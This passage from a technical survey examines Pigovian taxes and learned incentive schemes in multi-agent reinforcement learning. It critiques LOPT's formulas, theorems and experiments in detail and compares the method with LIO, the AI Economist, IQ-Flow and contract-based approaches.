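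For three or more agents, Yan and colleagues prove that play converges to the target from any starting point, even if the planner doesn't know how fast each agent adjusts. The proof requires concave payoffs and welfare, and payments that make the adjustment process stable. The planner must also know the payoff functions, so the result does not apply when payoffs are private information.

If the planner gives some agents more weight than others, the best outcome for its weighted objective may lower the sum of payoffs, and then no balanced payments could compensate everyone. The planner therefore has to choose a target that does not lower the sum. With very unequal weights, the best such target leaves the sum unchanged, so no agent gains, including the one the planner wanted to favour.

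The participation guarantee also applies only to the final outcome, so an agent may be worse off while play is still adjusting. The guarantee is relative to a world where no one takes part, and an agent might do better than the final outcome if it could stay out while the others went ahead.

The table compares the classes of game in this section.

| Class of game | Tax or payment | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
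|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Markov games | Not designed to improve the bound | Every equilibrium within a factor of $(1+\beta)/\alpha$ | Smoothness inequality holds for all pairs of policies |
| Markov potential games | Any tax that gives agents a common potential, such as full payment of others' rewards | Policy gradient reaches an equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Small steps; every state can occur; policies converge |
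| Separate states | Difference reward at each stage, with withdrawal as baseline | Optimum is an equilibrium; every equilibrium within a factor of 2 if contributions overlap | Agents affect and respond to only their own states |
| Congestion games over time | Marginal-cost toll at the time of use | Every equilibrium optimal | Very large population; crowd does not affect transitions; welfare concave |
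| Linear-quadratic games | Linear payments learned over many seasons | Planner's average excess cost and budget imbalance fall to zero | Known dynamics; agents play the unique equilibrium every season |
| Concave one-round games with gradual adjustment | Pigovian slope plus balanced transfers | Convergence to the optimum, with no agent worse off than without payments | At least three agents; known payoffs; welfare is the sum of payoffs |

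## Taxes learned by deep reinforcement learning: what is proved and what is measured

Deep reinforcement learning researchers often study environments where nobody can calculate a tax by formula, because agents see images and the planner doesn't know how actions change later states. One response is to train a neural network to set the tax while the agents learn. The most explicitly Pigovian method of this kind is LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax), which Hua and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Neither of its two theorems bounds how bad an equilibrium of the taxed game can be or shows that the agents and the network converge.

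### How LOPT sets taxes

At each step, a central network called the tax planner sees the state of the environment and every agent's action. It then chooses a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent. Agent $i$ gives up the share $\theta_i$ of its current reward and receives the share $\delta_i$ of all the revenue, so its reward changes by

$$F_i=-\theta_i r_i+\delta_i\sum_j\theta_j r_j.$$

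Each agent learns from $r_i+F_i$, and the planner learns from the sum of the untaxed rewards. In the experiments, tax rates lie between 0 and 1, and allowance rates add up to 1. A "bank" lets the planner save revenue for later steps, and a penalty discourages a gap between taxes and allowances over an episode.

Taxes of this form can solve a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, suppose the planner takes half of a lone defector's reward of 5 and gives it to the cooperator, so that each has 2.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2.5 and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and the planner pays out exactly what it collects in every outcome.

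### The welfare-loss formula

The tax that LOPT is supposed to approximate is different. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of all agents' rewards after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a^*$ be the optimal joint action. Hua and colleagues define agent $i$'s externality as

$$E_i=Q^*(s,a^*)-Q(s,a^*_{-i},a_i),$$

the welfare lost when agent $i$ alone departs from the optimum. They then *add* this loss to the agent's reward. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal “Pigovian Tax” in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a three-page extended abstract, also define the reward change as plus the loss. The proof of LOPT's first theorem, however, uses a tax rate that *subtracts* the loss.

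The sign matters, and neither version is the Pigovian tax. Neither paper makes the following calculation. Suppose an agent gains $g$ by departing from the optimum and does harm $h$ to the others, so the welfare loss is $h-g$. The last column uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, where $g=2$ and $h=3$.

| Change in the agent's reward | Net gain from departing | Departure deterred if | Net gain in the example |
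|---|---|---|---|
| Loss added, as printed | $g+(h-g)=h$ | Never, if $h>0$ | 3 |
| Loss subtracted, as in the proof | $g-(h-g)=2g-h$ | $g<h/2$ | 1 |
| Harm subtracted (Pigovian tax) | $g-h$ | $g<h$ | −1 |

As printed, the formula gives an agent that departs a net gain equal to the harm it does to the others. If the sign is reversed, the charge is still reduced by the agent's own gain. It therefore fails to deter departures whose private gain is between half the harm and the whole harm, all of which lower welfare.

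Hua and colleagues illustrate their method with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaped rewards make cooperation dominant. Subtracting the loss does not resolve the dilemma with the original payoffs, but it can make cooperation dominant when the temptation to defect is small. For example, if a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, the loss would be 2 and the defector would keep 2, less than the 3 from cooperating.

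The formula also cannot produce subsidies. No departure from the optimum can raise welfare, so $E_i$ is never negative, and it is zero for every agent that acts as it would at the optimum. An agent that does unpaid work for the others therefore has the same measured externality as one that does nothing for them, provided both act as they would at the optimum.

Hua and colleagues also replace the long-run totals with rewards in the current step when they restate the target in terms of tax rates, which removes future rewards from the formula. In Cleanup, one of their test environments, agents earn 1 for each apple they collect and nothing for cleaning a polluted river, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans. Suppose the optimum requires an agent to clean, but it collects an apple instead. Total reward in that step rises by 1, so the restated loss is −1. Subtracting this loss from the agent's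 reward would give it a bonus for leaving the river dirty. As the fishing example showed, the correct tax in a Markov game has to include harm to the others' continuation values.

### What the two theorems show

The first theorem says that if we treat the other agents' actions as part of the environment, some tax and allowance rates always make $F_i$ equal to the target. For an agent that does harm, the proof sets its allowance rate to zero and its tax rate to

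$$\theta_i=\frac{E_i}{r_i},$$

so that the agent pays $E_i$. For the lone defector this rate is 1/5, but the planner would have to take more than 2/5 to make defection unattractive.

The division fails when the agent earns nothing in the current step. The factory that drove a laundry out of business at no cost to itself had no reward in that period, so no tax rate on its reward could charge it for the damage. When the reward is small compared with the loss, the required rate exceeds 100%, which the planner network cannot output. A planner could instead tax the factory more heavily in later steps when the laundry is gone, but that would not satisfy the theorem's claim that the rates match the target at every step.

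The proof treats agents that benefit others as a similar case. But allowances come from other agents' taxes, and if nobody collects an apple in a step of Cleanup, there is nothing to tax. The bank reduces this problem in the experiments, but the theorem's formula doesn't include it.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the planner can only approximate the optimal tax. The second theorem is meant to justify the approximation. It starts with a planner whose taxes already maximise total reward, and ignores "interactive influences" from other agents. The theorem then says that the learned tax is "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal one. In the proof, this phrase amounts to the condition that an agent which departs from the optimum, while the others keep to it, gets less after tax than its untaxed reward at the optimum:

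$$r_i(s,a^*_{-i},a_i)+F_i<r_i(s,a^*).$$

If the condition failed, the proof argues, the agent would depart and total reward would fall, so some other tax policy would do better.

That inference leaves out payments at the optimum. Suppose the planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses money from the bank to pay each agent 3 when both cooperate. A lone defector still gets 5, which is more than the untaxed 3, so the condition fails. But mutual cooperation now earns each agent 6, so neither agent gains by defecting alone. The taxes therefore support the highest possible total reward even though they violate the condition.

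Comparing taxed rewards on both sides would repair this step of the proof. The theorem would then show, at most, that no agent gains in the current time step by being the only one to deviate from the optimum. This is a one-step version of the weakest of the four guarantees, that the optimum is an equilibrium. It would not cover an equilibrium such as mutual hare in the stag hunt, where each agent's choice is a response to the other's. The theorem's premise excludes such influences between agents.

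### Where the planner's learning signal comes from

The second theorem assumes that the planner has found the best taxes, so LOPT also needs a learning rule that finds them. It uses policy gradient. If $o$ is what the planner observes, $z$ its choice of rates and $\pi_p$ its policy, the part of the update that concerns welfare is an average of

$$\nabla\log\pi_p(z\mid o)\;Q_p(o,z),$$

where $Q_p$ is the total reward the planner expects after choosing $z$. Rates that precede higher total reward become more likely.

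There is a problem with this rule as the paper describes it. The planner sets the rates after seeing the agents' actions, and the agents choose later actions from what they observe in the environment, which does not include the rates. While the agents' policies stay fixed, the rates therefore cannot affect anyone's actions or untaxed rewards. $Q_p$ then depends on $o$ but not on $z$, and the average update is zero, because

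$$\sum_z\pi_p(z\mid o)\,\nabla\log\pi_p(z\mid o)=\nabla\sum_z\pi_p(z\mid o)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Taxes affect total reward only later, when agents that have learned from taxed rewards change their behavior, and the formula has no term for this effect. This derivation is not in the paper. The reported experiments suggest that the planner learns useful taxes, so the implementation may provide a signal that the written description omits. For example, the agents' networks might receive the current tax rates.

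LOPT also updates the planner and the agents in the same iteration, using the same record of play. Maheshwari and colleagues' proof of convergence in one-round games requires that taxes change much more slowly than the agents' actions and that every tax has a unique equilibrium. The LOPT theorems include neither condition. They concern taxes that exist or are already optimal, and do not address how training would reach them.

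### Escape Room

The experiments are therefore the main evidence for LOPT. The simpler environment, Escape Room, has a start position, a lever and a door. An agent receives a reward of 10 if it moves to the door while enough other agents are at the lever. It loses 1 for any other move to a new position and nothing for staying put. The episode ends when an agent opens the door or after five steps. Hua and colleagues test Escape Room with two agents, where one is needed at the lever, and with three agents, where two are needed.

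With two agents, the highest total reward is 10 − 1 = 9, and with three it is 10 − 2 = 8. The paper reports that LOPT quickly converges to the optimum, but it lists the values for two and three agents as "8 and 9 respectively", the reverse of what its payoffs imply.

The baselines for LOPT included ordinary policy gradient, two versions of it in which agents could also give one another rewards, and two versions of LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward others. Ordinary policy gradient ended with negative total reward. The two versions with reward-giving sometimes got agents through the door, but not consistently. LIO came close to the optimum but fluctuated more than LOPT.

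Hua and colleagues also found that the planner heavily taxed the agent that opened the door and gave allowances to the agents that pulled the lever. They interpret this as a tax on the door-opener's negative externality. But by the definition used for the marginal-contribution tax, the door-opener does no harm. With the other agent's action fixed, that agent loses 1 by moving to the lever whether or not anyone opens the door. The lever-puller creates a benefit of 11, because the other agent gains 10 at the door instead of losing 1. A pure Pigovian scheme would pay the lever-puller 11 and charge the door-opener nothing.

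The planner can't cover that from a total reward of 9, and it doesn't need to, because any transfer of more than 1 and less than 10 from the door-opener to the lever-puller leaves both better off than if they had stayed at the start. The learned payments look like a balanced division of the gains that makes cooperation worthwhile, not an estimate of each agent's externality.

Even the exact Pigovian tax would leave a bad equilibrium in this game. Suppose both agents' policies are to stay at the start whatever happens. If one agent moved to the lever, total reward would fall by 1 because the other would never use the door, so neither gains by changing its policy alone. Learners can probably escape this outcome easily, since an agent that tries the door while the lever is down earns 10 at once. LOPT's success in Escape Room is evidence that learners find the good outcome in a small game, but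 it does not show that the taxed game has no bad equilibria.

### Cleanup

Cleanup is much harder because the benefit of cleaning arrives later and mostly goes to whoever is near the apples. Two agents played 50-step episodes on a 7 × 7 map, a 10 × 10 map, and a version of the 10 × 10 map in which agents could not rotate. Five agents played 1,000-step episodes on an 18 × 25 map. There, an agent could also fine others, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hit by 50.

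The two-agent comparisons included LIO, standard learning algorithms, and methods that give agents extra rewards for avoiding inequality, influencing others or satisfying their curiosity. The five-agent comparison covered only PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and the methods based on influence and curiosity. The learning curves in the 2023 extended abstract run to 20 million steps for two agents on the 10 × 10 map and to 150 million for five agents.

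Hua and colleagues report that LOPT reached higher total reward than the alternatives in every setting. In an example episode, five agents divided the work, with some mainly cleaning, others mainly harvesting and others doing both. The planner gave them different taxes and allowances according to what they contributed, and waste stayed relatively low.

These results support the claim that LOPT raises welfare compared with the tested alternatives, but they provide less support for the claim that it does so by learning the optimal Pigovian tax. Hua and colleagues do not compare LOPT with agents that all receive the team reward, which has the same equilibria as a marginal-contribution tax. They also do not compare the learned payments with exact externalities, which they could have calculated in Escape Room.

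Some of LOPT's lead may also come from other differences between the methods. Its planner sees the whole map and all agents' actions, whereas each agent in the comparison methods sees only its surroundings. In two-agent Cleanup, LOPT's learning settings resemble those of PPO, while LIO's resemble those of a simpler actor-critic method. Comparing LOPT and LIO with the same underlying learner would separate the effect of the taxes from that of the learning algorithm.

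The paper reports no test of whether an agent could gain by deviating. A simple test would be to freeze the planner and all agents but one, then train the remaining agent from scratch on its taxed reward. If it did better than before, the original policies were not an equilibrium. Failure to do better would be only limited evidence that they were, because the new training run might have missed a profitable policy. High total reward does not establish an equilibrium either, since agents can be at the optimum for a while before one of them learns to exploit the others.

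The curves show 95% confidence intervals, but the paper does not give the number of training runs. The authors did not release code with the paper, citing lack of time. Anyone replicating the results would also have to resolve an inconsistency in the description of Cleanup. When there is only a little waste, the printed formula for apple growth gives probabilities above the stated maximum. On the five-agent map with 10% waste, for example, it gives 0.11, but the maximum is 0.05.

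### LIO and the AI Economist

Researchers had already trained networks to set incentives before LOPT. LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which Jiachen Yang and colleagues published in 2020, has no central planner. Instead, each agent can pay others. It learns which payments to make by calculating how a payment would change the recipients' next learning update and how their new behaviour would affect its own reward. LIO's gradient therefore includes the effect missing from LOPT's written formula.

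This calculation requires knowing or modeling how the other agents learn. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, provided the agents have no memory of earlier rounds and follow exact gradients. LOPT has no such convergence theorem, but the LIO theorem covers only one small game. Each LIO agent rewards others to increase its own reward, so the method's objective is not, in general, to maximize total welfare.

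In The AI Economist, by Stephan Zheng and colleagues (2022), a central planner sets income taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade them and build houses for money. The agents can see the current tax rates and adjust to them within an episode, so ordinary reinforcement learning can give the planner a useful signal. The planner's objective was a better balance between equality and productivity rather than the largest sum of rewards, and it taxed income rather than harm. The study measured outcomes in simulations and did not prove a bound on equilibria.

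### IQ-Flow

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) is designed to avoid LIO's need to know how the agents learn. A central network uses only recorded play to add incentives to the agents' rewards. In a two-agent dilemma, each agent gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The incentives are meant to make $R>T$ and $S>P$, so that cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

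In longer games, the network estimates how each action affects three totals: the agent's reward without incentives, the agent's reward with them, and the group's reward. For each recorded situation, it holds the other agents' actions fixed and finds the action that is best for the group. If a different action is better for the agent even with the current incentives, training shifts the incentives towards the group's best action. If the same action is best for both, the main training loss does not change the incentives, which avoids unnecessary payments.

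In the stag hunt described earlier, holding the others' actions fixed again makes hunting hare the group's best response to a hare hunter, since welfare is then 6 instead of 3. IQ-Flow's training target would therefore favour hunting hare, although the stated aim of making $S$ larger than $P$ would require hunting stag. More generally, if every estimate in a one-round game were exact and training succeeded completely, the equilibria without randomisation would be the joint actions where no agent can raise welfare by changing only its own action, as under the marginal-contribution tax. This inference is not in the paper, which lists a method and its demonstrations as its contributions, not a theorem about equilibria.

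IQ-Flow outperformed ID, a version of LIO with a central planner, in Escape Room and two-agent Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents that learned under a previously trained IQ-Flow network also did significantly better than agents that shared the team reward, a comparison that LOPT lacks. Guresti and colleagues note that sharing the average reward removes the dilemma but has led to poor results in earlier work. Such comparisons are useful even without new theorems, because two reward schemes can have the same good equilibria and still differ greatly in how easily agents learn from them.

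### Contracts between agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) takes a different approach and proves an equilibrium theorem for it. Before a Markov game begins, an agent can propose a contract under which agents transfer reward to one another depending on what happens in the game. The transfers are binding if the other agents accept; otherwise, the agents play the original game. By the theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with this contracting stage is socially optimal. Subgame-perfect means that the agents' policies are an equilibrium after every possible history, including one in which the contract is refused.

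The original Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Without a contract, both agents defect and get 1. The first agent could propose a contract under which a lone defector pays the other agent 3, and charge the second agent a fee of 1.99 for signing. Cooperation is dominant under this contract and gives each agent 3 before the fee. The second agent ends up with 3 − 1.99 = 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it would get by refusing, and the first gets 3 + 1.99 = 4.99.

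The same reasoning works for any two-agent game in which the agents can write a suitable contract. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible welfare and $v$ the second agent's payoff if it refuses. The first agent can propose a contract that secures the optimum and leaves the second with just over $v$, so in any equilibrium the first agent must get at least $W^*-v$. The second gets at least $v$, because it can refuse. Since $W^*$ is the maximum, their payoffs add up to exactly $W^*$. Unlike the Pigovian tax in the stag hunt, contracting leaves no inferior equilibrium, because a first agent that expected one could profit by proposing such a contract.

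The theorem needs strong assumptions. The Markov game must be fully observed, the agents must be able to bind themselves to the transfers, and the possible contracts must include one that makes the optimum the agents' best choice after signing. The argument above also requires play after a refusal to be the same whichever contract the second agent refused. With more than two agents, if all of them must accept and they answer at the same time, each could refuse because it expects another to refuse. A general proof has to exclude this, for instance by having them answer in turn.

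A proposer also has to find a good contract, which can be as hard as finding the optimum itself. The theorem does not guarantee that learning agents will find one, so Christoffersen and colleagues rely on experiments for that claim. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning methods reached socially optimal behaviour in one-round dilemmas and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. The gains can be divided very unequally. In the example, the proposer takes almost all of them.
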